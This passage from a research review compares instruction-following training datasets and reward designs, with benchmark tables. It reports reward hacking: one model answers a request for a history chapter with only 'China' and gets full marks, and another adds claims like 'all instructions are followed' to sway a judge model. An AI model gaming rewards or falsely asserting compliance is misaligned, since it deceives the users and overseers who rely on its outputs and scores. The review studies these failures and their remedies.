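|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
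| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16.0 points but lowered AdvancedIF by 1.8 and ComplexBench by 0.8. Training on LIFT-Train raised these scores by 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points, respectively. The last two gains are tiny, though *LIFT* presents them as a sign that LIFT-Train generalises better. The 0.9-point gain on AdvancedIF amounts to about 15 conversations, and the standard error of a single score there is about 1.2 points. Neither dataset clearly changed the score on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench.

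The firmer result is that a large gain on unseen format rules brought no gain on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench. Similarly, LIFT-Train added 40 points on LIFT-Bench, which shares its generator, constraint types and judge, but about one point or less on every other benchmark.

The two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their rewards. The prompts in LIFT-Train are for documents on encyclopedia topics, while those in IFTrain are a wide range of ordinary requests with rules attached. A model might learn less about users' requests from writing thousands of encyclopedia-style documents, whatever the reward.

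In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on four mixtures: tasks with outlines, tasks without outlines, both together, and both together with some of IFTrain's templates added. Adding the templates made little difference to the overall score, but they scored these runs only on LIFT-Bench, which contains none of the added constraints. The format templates therefore did little for document writing, but they may have helped on IFBench or AdvancedIF.

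The layout of the prompt had a clearer effect. Training only on tasks with outlines raised the score on tasks without them from 60.4 to 80.5 percent, while training on both kinds raised it to 89.6 percent. Training only on tasks without outlines raised the score on tasks with them from 69.1 to 79.8 percent, while training on both kinds raised it to 91.9 percent. Training on one layout therefore produced about 69 percent of the gain from training on both in the first case and 47 percent in the second, even though the constraint types, topic source and judge were the same.

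### Short answers with full marks

Training on IFTrain shortened Qwen2.5-7B's median answer on validation prompts from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. By then, 38 percent of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution with no word repeated more than four times, the model answered only "China" and received full marks.

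Median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words under LIFT-Train, partly because the prompts ask for documents. But length didn't drop sharply under the version without outlines either, and its prompts are closer to IFTrain's.

Pyatkin and colleagues had seen similar damage in 2025. The full recipe that added 19 points to Tülu 3 8B's IFBench score also lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. In AlpacaEval, a judging model compares responses to ordinary requests, most of which have no format rules. The model had therefore become worse at answering ordinary requests too, and the drop can't be explained by awkward constraints that make a good answer harder to write.

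Yoon and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, because they trained five setups on the combined IFEval and IFTrain templates and scored each type of constraint in ComplexBench separately. The table shows averages over the five setups, in percent, with results for their remedy, CALIF, in the last column.

| Type of constraint | Before training | Constraint reward only | With CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
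| Format | 53.4 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| Words | 61.3 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| Meaning | 61.1 | 57.2 | 63.9 |
| Usefulness | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.6 |

With the constraint reward alone, four of the five setups improved on format, but all five got worse on words, meaning and usefulness. The decline on words is surprising because the training data included several keyword templates. Shorter answers are a likely cause, since they leave less room for the required terms and the facts.

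Quality also fell on IFBench prompts that the models passed both before and after training, by an average of 1.26 points out of 10. On prompts that they failed before training and passed afterwards, it fell by 2.05 points.

Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on was a partial exception. Its score on the single-request part of AdvancedIF rose from 41.1 to 44.6 percent, and it improved on all three FollowBench measures. Its scores for words, meaning and usefulness still fell by about a point or less. Reasoning may help a model find an answer that satisfies both the rule and the request.

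### Remedies and their cost

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response. If meeting the constraint is worth 1, a response that meets it gets a reward of 2 when its preference score is above a threshold and 0.5 when it is below. A response that fails the constraint gets 0, whatever its preference score.

This raised AlpacaEval to 31.6, recovering 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost. But IFBench reached only 30 percent, so the model kept 4.5 of the 19.1 points that the full recipe had gained. Some of that shortfall may come from the training setup, since this run used 8 samples per prompt instead of the usual 16 and stopped after 1,100 steps.

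A simpler option is to penalise the model more heavily for moving away from its starting version. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B. With a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality, the IFBench score rose only from 22.2 to 23.0 percent.

Their own method, CALIF, uses the starting model as a rough check on relevance. It measures how likely that model would be to write the response if it saw only the request, without the constraint. "China" is an unlikely reply to a request for a chapter of history, so its likelihood would be low. The method works in three steps:

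1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt with and without its constraints. The likelihoods of these two answers, both measured against the request alone, set a lower and an upper limit.
2. During training, a response that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood falls between the limits. Below the lower limit, it gets only the usual reward.
3. Above the upper limit, it gets nothing.

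The upper limit is there because a model can exploit a likelihood reward too. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat predictable phrases. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

With CALIF, the average IFBench score across the five setups rose by 7.7 points, and quality held steady. That is about 43 percent of the 18-point gain from the constraint reward alone, and some of the rest of that gain had probably come from responses like "China".

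Rewards that cover content need safeguards too. When AdvancedIF's developers, He and colleagues, trained Llama 4 Maverick on lists of criteria, it began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to raise its score from the judge model. They fine-tuned the judge on human judgments and added two criteria to every prompt, one against odd additions like these and one against unfinished answers. The trained model gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF and 2.9 on MultiChallenge. Its IFEval score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0 percent, though it had little room to improve there.

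### Training on expert-written criteria

The largest reported transfer comes from a small dataset of about 900 prompts written by experts, which Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used to train Qwen3-4B, with reasoning, in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19, and the reward is the fraction of criteria that a judging model marks as met. The tasks are mostly professional ones such as business writing and scheduling. One constraint, for example, forbids assigning anyone with a religious dietary restriction to prepare pork, so the model has to work out which employees that excludes.

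| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| Single requests | 34.1% | 40.1% | 6.0 |
| Instructions from earlier messages | 28.8% | 35.9% | 7.1 |
| System prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% | 12.4 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |
| Keeping the first instruction | 23.6% | 45.7% | 22.1 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 33.5% | 44.0% | 10.5 |
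| Remembering the user's details | 59.5% | 65.3% | 5.8 |

Every training prompt was a single message, yet the biggest gains were on system prompts and long conversations. In one conversation, the user first asks for answers of at most three sentences, then eight turns later asks how to photograph the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in all four attempts, and the trained model wrote three. The three-sentence limit is a format rule, as are many of the instructions in this part of MultiChallenge, so part of the 22-point gain comes from following earlier format rules rather than requests about content.

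The table from Mehta and colleagues leaves out MultiChallenge's fourth category, editing the right version of a text. Judging by the overall scores, the score for that category rose by only one or two points.

AdvancedIF may not be fully independent of the training data. Mehta and colleagues, who describe it as an independent test with different authors, work at Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written training data. Surge also wrote AdvancedIF's prompts and criteria for Meta, and says in its own account of the training that it helped build the test. Even with different individual writers, the two datasets may share a house style, such as how they split a request into criteria. MultiChallenge comes from another company, Scale AI, so the 10.1-point gain on it is better evidence of transfer. That gain is statistically significant on 273 conversations, though it comes from a single training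 run.

Surge AI explains the gains by arguing that tracking many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one message or over nine turns. This is plausible, but Mehta and colleagues did not test it. They ran no comparison with fewer criteria per prompt, with only format criteria, or with the same number of prompts from IFTrain. The gains could come from the content, the number of criteria per prompt, the realistic tasks, the careful wording of the criteria, or some mixture of these.

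Larger training recipes don't separate the causes either. In *Rufus-Air*, a stage that included a judge with written criteria raised IFBench from 63.8 to 77.8 percent and MultiChallenge from 31.1 to 55.8. Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose constraint stage relied on program checks, scored higher on IFBench but lower on MultiChallenge. The models also differ in size and in the rest of their training, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the cause.

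### Breadth within a family and across families

Adding requirements about content broadens a dataset across families of constraints, rather than within one family as another format template does. The next table lists the changes in AdvancedIF scores, in points. The rows for Yoon and colleagues are averages over five setups and cover only single requests.

| Training data | What the reward covers | Change |
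|---|---|---|
| IFTrain, in *LIFT* | Format rules | −1.8 |
| IFEval and IFTrain templates, in Yoon and colleagues | Format rules | −0.7 |
| The same prompts with CALIF | Format rules and likelihood | +3.5 |
| LIFT-Train | Format and content | +0.9 |
| He and colleagues' prompts | Expert-style criteria | +6.7 |
| ComplexConstraints | Expert-written criteria | +8.4 |

Both runs that rewarded only format rules lost ground. This may favour breadth across families, but at least part of the apparent failure to transfer was damage from reward hacking, which more templates of the same kind would not repair. CALIF used the same templates and prompts as the run above it in the table, and changing the reward alone gained 4.2 points.

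Expert-written content criteria may have only a small advantage for single requests. On that part of AdvancedIF, Qwen3-4B with reasoning gained 5.1 points with CALIF, and Mehta and colleagues reported a gain of 6.0 for what appears to be the same model. The starting scores were seven points apart, so the two setups were not identical. CALIF also needed about a hundred times as many prompts. The case for adding other families of constraint is strongest for system prompts and long conversations, because ComplexConstraints had its largest gains there and Yoon and colleagues did not test them.

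Training on LIFT-Train barely helped on any outside test, which suggests that adding content requirements is not enough by itself. Its constraints come from more than one family, but every task is to write a document. ComplexConstraints covers seven kinds of task, which may be why it transferred better, although the stronger starting model could also explain the difference.

Researchers could test this by training the same model in three separate runs on the same requests, with format criteria, content criteria or an equal mixture, keeping the number of criteria per prompt fixed. All three runs would need the same check on response quality. Without it, the format-only run would probably do worst because of answers like "China", and researchers would learn little about the effect of breadth.

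Counting constraint types would not have predicted any of these results. *LIFT* lists nine types in LIFT-Train, compared with IFTrain's 29 templates, but one of the nine, "content", covers thousands of different requirements about thousands of topics.
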